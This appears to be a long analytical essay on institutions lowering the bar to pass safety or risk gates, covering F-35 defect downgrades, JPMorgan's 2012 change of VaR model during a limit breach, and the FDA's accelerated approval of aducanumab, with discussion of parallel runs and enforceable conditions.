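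- The F-35A's emergency tailhook swings up and damages the aircraft. The board moved this from medium priority in Category 1 to high priority in Category 2, and the test sites agreed.

The tailhook decision came with an instruction to study repair and replacement costs to define the difference between "major" and "non-major" damage. Major damage is one of the criteria for Category 1, so the board lowered the grade before settling the definition it depended on. However, because the test sites agreed, this is a weaker example of managers overruling testers than the other two.

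Few people at the meeting were independent of the programme, either. POGO counted 11 members of the F-35 board and 11 people from the test forces at two bases. Sources told POGO that these testers effectively worked for the programme office. Only three people came from the operational test team, the most senior of them a major. One lieutenant colonel represented the units that would fly the jet in combat, and the Navy and Marine Corps sent no one from their combat units.

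Programme office spokesman Joe DellaVedova defended the meeting in Harkins's *Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops* (2018). He said the board met regularly, used data and input from the military's operators to set categories, and had those operators approve the results. Lockheed Martin said the open defects posed no imminent threat to flight safety. The attendance list would not show any approval the operators gave outside the meeting, so both accounts can be accurate on that point.

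The minutes are good evidence that the board changed 19 grades and recorded little reasoning for most of them. That doesn't establish that the board had no reasons, because engineers may have kept test data in the individual deficiency reports. "No plan" is similarly ambiguous. For the bomb coordinates, POGO wrote that the minutes did not indicate whether a plan existed, so the board may not have decided to leave the defect alone.

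POGO also chose which defects to describe, and it was asking Congress to make additional F-35 money depend on corrections. In its letter to the defence committees, it said it believed programme leaders were trying to mislead Congress. The approaching deadline gave the programme office a motive, but nothing POGO quoted from the minutes mentions the schedule or Congress.

The minutes also don't record how the office treated its other serious defects. Subtracting 19 from GAO's count of 111 leaves 92, and Dan Grazier, who wrote POGO's report, asked what had happened to those. The figure of 92 is approximate because GAO's count was five months old, and engineers could have closed some defects and found others by June.

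### When a workaround justifies a lower grade

A workaround can justify moving a defect to a lower category. If a defect is in Category 1 because it could destroy the aircraft, and a new procedure reliably prevents that, Category 1 overstates the risk. But the procedure has to work in the conditions where the defect matters. For example, a pilot can set the transponder by hand before ejecting, but will often have no time. The procedure also must not remove an ability the aircraft needs, or the defect may belong in Category 1 for a different reason.

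Later downgrades are a fairer test of the programme office's argument, because the office said what it had done about each one. In June 2019, Defense News revealed 13 Category 1 problems. By April 2020, the office had moved five of them to Category 2. The control problem counts as two because it affected two versions of the jet.

| Defect | What the programme office did | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
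| Partner countries feared that the F-35's logistics software revealed their flight operations to the US | Released a first version of a tool giving them more control over the data, in April 2019 | Partial fix |
| Wrong parts records kept grounding jets | Improved the data, which made the problem rarer and smaller; downgraded in January 2020 | Partial fix |
| F-35C hard to control with its nose more than 20 degrees above the airflow | Changed the software and gave pilots a clearer indication of the angle; downgraded in May 2019 | Partial fix and pilot aid |
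| The same problem in the F-35B | The same changes; downgraded in July 2019 | Partial fix and pilot aid |
| F-35B engine short of thrust in a hover on a hot day | Changed software and procedures, by March 2020 | Fix and workaround |

Something changed in the aircraft, its software or its data in all five cases, so the defects were not simply relabelled. The case for the engine is strongest, because the office said its performance was back at the level originally specified, which a test can confirm. The case for the control problem is less clear. Pilots had reported unpredictable pitching, yawing and rolling in the kind of hard manoeuvre they would use to dodge a missile. A better angle display helps them manage this, but test results would have to show whether it helps enough in combat. The office cited security classification and would not explain further how it had resolved or downgraded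 the defects, so outsiders cannot check the size of the improvement.

None of the five had the status "no plan to correct", which the office gave to other Category 1 defects when it closed them outright. The office told Defense News (*The Pentagon will have to live with limits on F-35's supersonic flights*, 2020) that it uses this label when a complete fix would not help the people who fly the aircraft enough to justify its cost.

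In one such defect, long supersonic flight at very high altitude could damage the tail of the F-35B and F-35C and spoil their stealth. Fixing it would have required a long effort to develop and flight-test a new coating. The office instead limited how long pilots could fly at high speed, and closed the matter in December 2019 with the services' agreement. It said both versions could still perform all their missions.

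Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute and a retired naval officer, thought the time limit mattered little, because F-35 pilots rarely need to fly supersonic, and they lose stealth and fuel when they do. A retired naval aviator called it "a pretty significant limitation" for a pilot evading a missile. Damage early in a deployment could also go unrepaired for months, because the repair cannot be done on a ship at sea. Documents that Defense News obtained indicated that the F-35C might be unable to make supersonic interceptions at all. If so, the time limit protected the tail but prevented the aircraft from performing a mission, which is also grounds for Category 1.

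The office had better evidence when it closed another defect under the same label. A burst tyre could cut a hydraulic line on the F-35A and F-35B. Engineers had changed the tyres early in development, and the office said no F-35 had ever lost both hydraulic systems to a burst. That record is stronger evidence than NASA's record with the shuttle's foam, because the engineers had dealt with the cause of the bursts.

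"No plan to correct" is at least a candid label. It works like an openly granted waiver, with a stated reason and the services' consent. But defects given this label drop out of the total of open Category 1 defects in the same way as those that have been fixed. The office also listed as closed a green glow in the pilot's helmet display, for which it had bought a better display, and a cold-weather battery warning that new software had fixed.

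### Full-rate production and the latest reports

Operational testing began in December 2018, three months late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2019) attributed the delay mainly to the need to resolve critical defects and to a grounding after an F-35B crashed. The gate therefore caused some of the delay, but officials told GAO that they had reduced the number of open defects partly by recategorising them.

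By October 2020, 10 of the F-35's 871 open defects were in Category 1, according to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Since January 2018, the number in Category 1 had fallen from 111 to 10, while the number in Category 2 had risen from 855 to 861. Downgrading many defects would produce this pattern, but so would fixing serious defects while continuing to find new minor ones. DOT&E did report that new discoveries had kept the total from changing much.

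Operational testing ended in September 2023, four years later than the programme had planned in 2018. By law, full-rate production could not begin until DOT&E had reported on whether the tests confirmed that the aircraft was effective and suitable for combat. The law did not require the report's conclusion to be favourable. DOT&E delivered a classified version in February 2024, and Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead* described its findings as serious shortcomings. The department approved full-rate production in March.

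DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that shortly before the approval, operational testers had stopped testing a newer version of the software, citing two Category 1 defects and poor stability. The services were also refusing new jets at the time because the software did not work properly on upgraded computers. In July 2024 they began accepting the jets with some combat functions switched off, so that pilots could at least train.

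By then, refusing approval at the full-rate gate would have blocked only a higher production rate. Lockheed Martin had been building F-35s for nearly thirteen years, and hundreds were already in service. Its 90 planned deliveries in 2018 were 56% of the yearly output planned for full-rate production.

Testers still use the top category, and it still has consequences. Their 2024 halt lasted about eight months, until they allowed limited testing to resume. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 17 reports against the same software, six of them in Category 1. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of an annual report dated March 2026, adds that the programme delivered no new combat capability to the field in that fiscal year. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’* reports that the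 programme office complained that an earlier DOT&E report left out corrective work.

F-35s could perform all their missions 38% of the time in fiscal 2021 and 25% of the time in fiscal 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to software delays on new jets, scarce parts and corrosion, and it would be a mistake to blame the decline on the 2018 downgrades.

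GAO's 2025 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, bears more directly on how the programme judges risk. It examined "major variance requests", in which a contractor asks to deliver an aircraft that departs from the contract's requirements, much like a concession under ISO 9001. It found that Lockheed Martin had delivered every lot of aircraft with major variances. In March 2025, 475 of 830 separate requests were still open, some after 15 years, according to The Edge Singapore. Programme officials told GAO that the variances were low risk and that all had closure plans, but they could not provide data to support either claim. In June the programme asked for more than $283 million, partly to correct some of the defects that led to the variances.

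## JPMorgan in 2012: a breached risk limit and a new risk model

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, changed the measurement itself, whereas F-35 officials had changed only the grades of defects. In January 2012 one of the bank's units broke a limit on how much it could expect to lose in a day. Two weeks later the bank adopted a new way of calculating that loss, which gave about half the old figure. The unit kept adding to its positions and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

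The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO). Its job was to manage the bank's excess cash while minimising risk, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that the market called him the London Whale.

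In January 2013, a task force of JPMorgan's own managers reported on what had happened. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

### Value at risk as a gate on trading

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given period, leaving out the worst cases. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in twenty.

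A simple way to calculate VaR is to apply the price changes of the last 100 trading days to today's positions. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $30 million, $22 million, $17 million, $14 million, $12 million and $10 million. The portfolio would have lost more than $10 million on five days in 100, so its VaR is $10 million. It would still be $10 million if the losses on those five days had been much larger.

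Suppose the bank sets a limit of $15 million. If the trader doubles every position, every loss doubles too, and the VaR rises to $20 million, which is over the limit. The trader then has to sell something, hedge, or ask for permission to exceed the limit. But if somebody replaces the model with one that halves every price change, the VaR falls back to $10 million. The trader can then keep the doubled positions, even though a repeat of the worst day would still cost $60 million.

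Banks have less conspicuous ways to lower VaR. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* mentions reducing the confidence level from 99% to 95%, or choosing a different period of price history. If losses follow a bell curve, that change in confidence level cuts VaR by about 29% without any trades.

### Two weeks in January

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and its risk also counted towards a $125 million limit for the whole bank. According to the Senate subcommittee, the CIO's derivatives caused breaches of both limits for four trading days in a row, from 16 to 19 January.

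On 23 January the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer, John Hogan, agreed to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied by email, "I approve." This was an openly recorded waiver with an expiry date, but the expected remedy was a new model. Senior managers were told in daily risk reports that a change to the CIO's model would soon end the breach.

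The old model put the CIO's VaR for Friday 27 January at $132 million. On Monday the bank's Model Review Group approved the new model, and the bank applied it to Friday's positions, which cut the figure to $66 million. This moved the CIO from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it, so the temporary increase could lapse the next day without anyone having to sell anything.

After that, the traders bought and sold on a much larger scale. The portfolio's net notional value, which is the face value of the debt its contracts covered after subtracting offsetting ones, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Notional value overstates what a bank can lose, since most of the companies will repay. Still, a risk limit ought to interrupt a threefold increase in three months.

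Under the new model, average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. GlobalCapital reported that JPMorgan later recalculated the average by the old method and got $129 million, 36% above the CIO's limit. To hold those positions under the old model, the CIO would have needed repeated permission to exceed its limit, and someone could have refused any of those requests.

### How the model got approved

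The CIO's traders had wanted a new model since 2011, because they thought the old one overstated their risk. A quantitative analyst in the London office built the new one. The bank's task force found that he had never developed a VaR model before and had too little support. He reported to a trader, Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised Iksil.

The CIO had a second reason to want a lower figure. The bank had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold and are calculated partly using risk models.

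The Model Review Group was outside the CIO, so it formally had some of the independence that Marshall's booster managers lacked when they waived their own launch constraint. But it depended on the CIO for tests and data, and it was reviewing the model while the CIO was over its limit. On 23 January, the day Dimon approved the temporary increase, the trader in charge told the analyst by email to "keep the pressure" on the people validating the model. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the email from the task force's report.

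The reviewers noticed a serious weakness. The model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The Model Review Group called this process "error prone" but approved the model conditionally, with an action plan that included automating the process. The group did not follow up, and nothing happened when the CIO failed to finish the work.

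The group also accepted only limited back-testing, the comparison of a model's past estimates with the losses that followed. Over 40 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% model's estimate about twice, but about 13% of the time, by luck, none will. So two months without such a loss can't establish that a model is too conservative or that a replacement is sound.

### Dividing by the wrong number

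In May, after the losses had grown, the bank's reviewers went back to the spreadsheets and found a mistake in a formula. The model used a measure of how much certain market rates moved from day to day. The analyst had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

If a rate rises from 100 to 120, the correct calculation divides the change of 20 by the average, 110, and gives about 18%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum, 220, and so gives 9%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, this mistake always halves the calculated change. Smaller changes make a portfolio look safer, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the error lowered the CIO's VaR.

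The error in this formula may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, even though both involve a factor of two. The task force did not know whether the error affected every instrument in the portfolio, and other parts of the calculation could have offset it. A correctly built version might also have given a lower figure than the old model, but nobody can tell how much lower from the numbers the CIO used that winter.

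Comparing the model with actual results should expose an error of this size fairly soon. If losses follow a bell curve, they will exceed a VaR set at half its correct value on about one day in five. That is about four days in a month of 20 trading days, compared with one for a correct model. But the comparison only works if daily losses are reported honestly, and investigators found that CIO traders had valued their positions too favourably in early 2012 to make their losses look smaller.

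### More than 330 breaches

The CIO also broke limits other than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisories from January to the end of April. This is not a count of separate decisions to take more risk, because the same positions could break several limits on the same day, and a breach that lasted a month would be counted again each day. But people in the CIO received warnings from different risk measures for months.

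One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The CIO was 100% over this limit in January, 270% over in early February and more than 1,000% over by mid-April. Its risk managers thought the measure was misleading for this portfolio and wanted to replace it. They may have been right, because it adds together contracts that don't move together. But they left the old limit in place without enforcing it while they discussed a better one.

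Another calculation, the comprehensive risk measure, estimates the loss over a year in extreme conditions. In late February, the estimate for this portfolio was $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed it as "garbage". The eventual loss came very close to that figure, partly by coincidence, since the measure describes an extreme case rather than a forecast. Even so, the bank should have investigated an estimate roughly a hundred times the daily VaR before anyone called it wrong.

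According to the subcommittee, the CIO's staff often responded to a breach by challenging the measure's accuracy and proposing a change that would lower the result. Any one of these objections could have been correct, but the pattern is more suspicious. People on the trading side found fault with measures that restrained them, and evidently didn't look as hard at the new VaR model, which let them take more risk within the limit.

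### The loss and the return to the old model

JPMorgan at first put the portfolio's first-quarter loss at $719 million. It published the $67 million average VaR with its quarterly results on 13 April, but didn't mention the change to its VaR model until 10 May. Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) reported that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said banks were supposed to disclose changes to a VaR model's characteristics.

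That day it also told investors that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle* quotes Dimon as saying that the bank now considered the new model "inadequate" and had gone back to the one it had used for several years. He added that banks constantly change and update their models. They do, which is one reason a change made during a breach can look like routine maintenance.

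JPMorgan later defended its April silence to the SEC by pointing out that it had adopted the new model and dropped it again before filing its quarterly report in May. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* describes a December 2012 letter in which the finance chief called this an "interim change" and argued that there had therefore been no model change under the disclosure rules. Whatever its legal merits, the argument would let a bank use a lenient measure while it mattered and then cite the reversal as a reason not to disclose it.

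On 13 July JPMorgan restated the first-quarter loss as about $1.4 billion and reported a total loss of $5.8 billion for the first half of 2012. By the end of the year the total was at least $6.2 billion. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to three US regulators and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A fourth US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fined the bank another $100 million in October. The SEC order concerned the bank's disclosures and internal controls, including its statement on 10 May that its disclosure controls were effective.

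The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. US prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses but dropped the charges in July 2017 after failing to extradite them, according to Wikipedia's *2012 JPMorgan Chase trading loss*. The charges concerned how the traders valued their positions, not the model.

### The bank's account and the Senate's

JPMorgan's task force accepted that the CIO's traders believed the old model was too conservative. According to its chronology, the analyst was working on the replacement in 2011, months before the breach, so the bank did not begin developing it in January to escape the limit. The task force still concluded that the model's approval and implementation were inadequate.

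The Senate subcommittee emphasised the timing, saying that the bank had rushed to adopt the model while the CIO was over both limits. It also said that the bank should have obtained approval from its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but had not. It saw the change as part of a wider habit of adjusting risk measures when the bank should have reduced positions.

Neither body was disinterested. Stephen Gandel's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Fortune, 2013) points out that the task force described its views on Dimon's responsibility as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, was campaigning for tighter limits on banks' trading on their own account. But the task force's findings on the model reflect badly on the bank that published them, so they are easier to believe than the findings on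 its chief executive.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. The CIO had an honest reason to develop a new model, and the breach gave it a reason to hurry. An earlier start on the model supports the bank's account of its motive but does much less to justify the approval, because the reviewers still had to decide whether this model, with its manual spreadsheets and limited testing, was ready on 30 January. If the CIO had been comfortably within its limits, the reviewers could have waited for the spreadsheets to be automated.

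A better model can be new evidence that the risk is lower, so replacing a measure after a breach is not always relabelling. JPMorgan's new model did not hold up as evidence, because reviewers found a mistake in its formula. The managers who approved the change did not know about the mistake, but they had a written warning that mistakes were likely.

### Running the old and new measures together

In a parallel run, an organisation calculates the old and new measures on the same positions for a period before dropping the old one. Until then, it still uses the old measure to decide whether the limit has been broken. Reviewers can see how far the two figures differ, ask which positions cause the gap, and compare both figures with the losses that follow.

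A parallel run also helps with a problem that would have remained even without the spreadsheet errors. The bank had set the $95 million limit under the old VaR model. For the first quarter of 2012, the new model's average VaR was about 52% of the old model's. On that ratio, the equivalent limit under the new model would be about $49 million, and the CIO's reported $67 million would still have breached it.

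If the old model really was too conservative, a converted limit would be too strict as well. The CIO could then have asked for a higher one and explained why it should be allowed to take more risk. Keeping the limit at $95 million while halving the measure gave the traders that extra room without anybody having to decide that they should have it. (The same problem arises when an AI developer redefines a capability threshold that a new model is close to crossing.)

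The approver should not benefit from a lower risk figure. The Model Review Group formally met this condition, but the CIO supplied the tests and decided how fast the review went. An independent reviewer also needs to run its own tests and be able to let the breach continue until it finishes. Running the old and new models in parallel has drawbacks, and it can be impossible if the old one has broken down, but JPMorgan's old model still worked, and the bank went back to it in May.

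JPMorgan changed its model again in early 2013. The new model was at least the fourth it had used for the portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank disclosed the change, gave consistency with similar products as its reason, and said the effect on average VaR was insignificant. It was more open than in 2012, but the averages it cited covered much larger trading businesses, so even a big change to one portfolio could have little effect on them.

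### What supervisors require when a model changes

US supervisors had recommended nearly all of this before the CIO's breach. In guidance from April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have models checked by people who neither built nor used them. They also described a "parallel outcomes analysis" for changed models, in which the bank tests the original and adjusted versions against actual results. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

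The US market-risk rule that took effect in January 2013 has more legal force. It covers the models that large trading banks use to calculate their capital. A bank needs its supervisor's written approval before it uses such a model. It must promptly notify the supervisor if it changes the model in a way that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets, or makes any material change to the model's assumptions. It must also compare daily results with its VaR estimates over roughly a year of trading, and hold more capital if losses exceed those estimates too often.

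European Union rules from 2015 come closer to requiring a parallel run. A bank that wants to change an approved market-risk model compares the results with and without the change for up to 15 trading days. If the difference is above set percentages, the bank needs its supervisor's permission to make the change. JPMorgan's reviewers needed a rule like this in January 2012, because it makes a large drop in measured risk a reason for closer review.

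Outside approval still depends on the regulator reading what the bank sends. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for not following up the notices it received from JPMorgan about the January breach and the coming model. In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed consent orders, formal agreements that required the bank to correct its failures. The bank told investors that many of the required steps matched those its own task force and board had recommended.

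## Aducanumab: from a failed case for approval to a conditional one

JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model on the promise of later work, which the CIO never finished. US drug law has an approval route that relies on a similar promise. In June 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this route to approve aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, two months after the agency's experts reacted unfavourably to the case for ordinary approval.

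### Ordinary and accelerated approval

For ordinary approval, a company must show that a drug is safe and that it improves how patients feel, how they function or how long they live. Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for longer survival, and doctors can measure it much sooner. The effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). The company must also run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists.

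A drug moved to the accelerated approval route keeps its original use, unlike a regraded factory part, so the confirmatory trial has to make up for the weaker evidence.

### Two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab is a monthly antibody infusion that clears amyloid plaques, the protein clumps that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two similarly designed trials, Study 301 and Study 302, with about 1,640 people in each.

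In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, because an interim analysis of their pooled data indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then analysed the trials separately, including results that arrived after the decision to stop, and found that Study 302 had succeeded and Study 301 had not. Patients on the high dose in Study 302 declined about 22% less on a dementia scale than those on placebo, according to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease*.

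The reanalysis was reasonable in itself, since pooling two trials can hide a success in one when the other fails. But Biogen and the FDA then had to explain why such similar trials disagreed, and they looked for explanations after seeing the results.

On 6 November 2020 the FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside experts. The FDA usually follows the advice of such committees but doesn't have to. The 11 members voted on four questions.

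| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed on its own, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier trial of 197 people support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, can Study 302 serve as the main proof that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

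The FDA did not ask the committee about accelerated approval. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's Office of Neuroscience, told the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The third question was the closest to the issue, but FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) referred to the "pathological hallmarks" of Alzheimer's, which include more than plaque. The six members who voted uncertain therefore did not necessarily doubt the drug's effect on plaque.

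### Three weeks in April

The FDA spent nine months considering aducanumab for ordinary approval. At a meeting on 7 April 2021, an internal council of experts gave unfavourable feedback. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022) that the agency had listed accelerated approval as an option in 2019 but did not appear to have considered it seriously until after that meeting.

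Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, held a briefing on the new route, accelerated approval, on 26 April. She and several other senior officials supported it. The director of biostatistics dissented, saying the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. The FDA told Biogen about the new route on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June. It had not put accelerated approval to the advisory committee or the internal council, and three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest.

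The FDA's own guidance counted against the new route. In its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's, the agency said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on markers such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It had not revised this guidance when it approved aducanumab.

HHS OIG found that the clinical lead and the clinical pharmacology office wanted ordinary approval, the statisticians wanted none, and senior officials chose accelerated approval, the route in between. The drug's supporters had therefore not simply lost the argument and then found an easier test. The officials' choice may have been an honest reading of uncertain data, but accelerated approval required evidence that reducing plaque predicts benefit, and a compromise between reviewers does not provide that evidence.

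### Contacts with Biogen and missing records

From July 2019, the FDA and Biogen analysed the trial data together. The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. They found no official record of what was said in at least 66 of the calls and exchanges. An FDA reviewer told them that Biogen had kept the records of the joint working meetings and emailed them to the agency.

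HHS OIG found records of only 13 meetings with Biogen in the drug's official file. Five were from the year of joint analysis, for which the House committees had counted at least 40. A reader of the file could see which route the FDA chose but could not work out how it and Biogen arrived at their shared analysis.

The FDA's statisticians raised concerns early on, after which the working group stopped inviting them, from around October 2019. They first saw the briefing document for the advisory committee two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after their colleagues and Biogen had begun drafting it. The FDA and Biogen wrote the document jointly, and FDA staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section.

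An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, concluded that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate given the need for a treatment, and that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's offices disagreed. After the congressional report, the FDA defended the contacts again, telling Fortune (2022) that its job was to interact with companies frequently so that it had adequate information for its decisions.

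Frequent contact with a company can improve a review, and the House committees did not show that it changed this decision. But the FDA official who led the joint work with Biogen also ran the office that recommended approval. Although the FDA is formally independent because it isn't responsible for Biogen's sales, an office that has spent a year helping to build a case is a poor judge of it. Because records are missing, outsiders can't check how much this affected the decision.

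### The argument for approval

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) conceded that the trials were "not adequate on their own" to show a benefit convincingly. They argued that the law provides accelerated approval for exactly this situation. Aducanumab had reduced plaque in all three trials, and larger reductions generally went with slower decline, as in published results for other antibodies. The earlier antibodies that had failed to help patients had removed less plaque or none.

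They also considered the harm of waiting, since Alzheimer's destroys abilities that patients never regain. Many patients and families had told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty in return for earlier access. The main known risk was swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which scans showed in 41% of patients on the drug and 10% on placebo. About three-quarters of the affected patients had no symptoms.

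Study 301 is a problem for this argument, because the drug removed plaque in that trial without slowing decline overall. The FDA answered that further modelling linked exposure to the drug with slower decline in both trials. But patients who receive more of a drug, or lose more plaque, may differ from the others in ways that also affect their decline. The statistical reviewer objected that Biogen had designed the trials to test patients' decline and that the data did not establish a compelling link between plaque and benefit. Choosing a new measure after seeing the results makes errors more likely, which is one reason researchers register a trial's outcomes in advance.

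Some new evidence emerged between the committee's vote and the approval. The FDA told Congress that it had relied partly on results for two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, and that not all of these results had been available in November 2020. Eli Lilly announced its donanemab results in January 2021 and published them in March. If new evidence is the test, the change of approval route was more than relabelling, though the advisory committee could have examined the same results.

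Later trials strengthened the FDA's case. A trial of lecanemab in 1,795 people found that it slowed decline, and the FDA gave the drug ordinary approval in 2023. Donanemab, which also removes amyloid plaque, received ordinary approval in 2024. But Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed to slow decline in two trials in 2022. That failure is consistent with the FDA's theory only if gantenerumab cleared too little plaque.

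These results make it more plausible that removing enough plaque helps patients. They don't show that aducanumab does, and they can't settle whether the evidence was good enough in April 2021. Researchers still disagreed in 2024. In *The controversy around anti-amyloid antibodies for treating Alzheimer’s disease*, the clinician Robin Howard calls the approval "perverse" and says it lowered the bar for other drugs. John Hardy, a molecular biologist, replies that many critics have moved from saying amyloid drugs would never work to saying they are too dangerous.

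The FDA was open about the change. On the day of the approval, Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that one trial had failed, and that the committee had rejected the other as primary evidence and had not discussed the accelerated route. The weakness was that nobody outside the chain of officials making the decision tested whether the drug met the new criterion.

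Congress created an accelerated approval council of senior FDA officials in December 2022. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on a drug, such as when reviewers disagree, an advisory committee has serious concerns, or the company relies on analyses outside its original plan. Aducanumab would have met all three conditions. The FDA refused, saying that this would waste scarce resources and that council members who advised on a drug might be unable to decide a later appeal over its withdrawal. It would accept advice from the leaders of the centre reviewing the drug, but the head of that centre had supported aducanumab's approval.

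HHS OIG had examined 24 accelerated approvals and found such concerns in three. All three were among the ten it had picked because people it interviewed were worried about them. It chose the other 14 at random and found no similar concerns. That is mildly reassuring, but if one approval in ten had such problems, a random sample of 14 would still include none about 23% of the time.

### Eight years to keep a promise

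Ron Petersen, an Alzheimer's specialist at the Mayo Clinic, told Alzforum that the best path was to approve the drug and require proof of benefit "in the near future". The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial and until February 2030 to report it. Cavazzoni stated that people with Alzheimer's live an average of four to eight years after diagnosis, so many of the first patients could have died before anyone knew whether the drug worked.

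The first label was also broad, covering everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. FDA officials had suggested the broad wording, arguing that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage and that patients might otherwise lose eligibility as they got worse. Biogen's staff had worried internally about the lack of evidence for patients at later stages. After a month of criticism, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

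In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, imposed a stricter condition by limiting coverage to patients in approved studies. The drug's initial list price was $56,000 a year, and Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of its target patients. By May the company was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug. In 2024 it announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The trial whose promise had justified the approval therefore never established whether the drug worked, and the FDA never had to decide what to do about a failed trial.

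### What makes a conditional pass enforceable

Four accelerated approvals show how much depends on the state of the confirmatory trial when the drug goes on sale. HPC was given to prevent premature birth, and eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease.

| Drug | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory trial | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 2011 | Failed in 2019 | FDA withdrew approval in April 2023 |
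| Eteplirsen | 2016 | Due in 2021, still unfinished eight years after approval | Approval remained in place |
| Aducanumab | 2021 | Due in 2029, ended early | Biogen stopped sales |
| Lecanemab | January 2023 | Had reported success in September 2022 | Ordinary approval later in 2023 |

Lecanemab's makers, Eisai and Biogen, met their condition within a year because they had nearly finished the work before the FDA granted conditional approval. A company that hasn't started its trial has less reason to hurry, because it can already sell the drug and bad results could end those sales. Patients may also be less willing to risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctors can prescribe the drug. HHS OIG reported in 2022 that more than a third of accelerated approvals with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the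 programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue.

A condition also needs a consequence that the regulator can apply quickly. When HPC's trial failed, the drug's maker refused to withdraw it and asked for a hearing, which was held two years later. Patients could still receive and pay for the drug throughout the dispute. Medicare's rule on aducanumab worked much faster because it restricted payment immediately and left the company to produce better evidence. The FDA doesn't pay for drugs, so it could not have copied that rule, but it could have set a shorter deadline and a narrower label from the start.

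An unmet condition can also weaken later decisions. While eteplirsen's benefit remained unconfirmed, the FDA approved three more drugs for the same disease based on the same surrogate endpoint. The clinical reviewer for one of them did not think the evidence clearly met the "reasonably likely" standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

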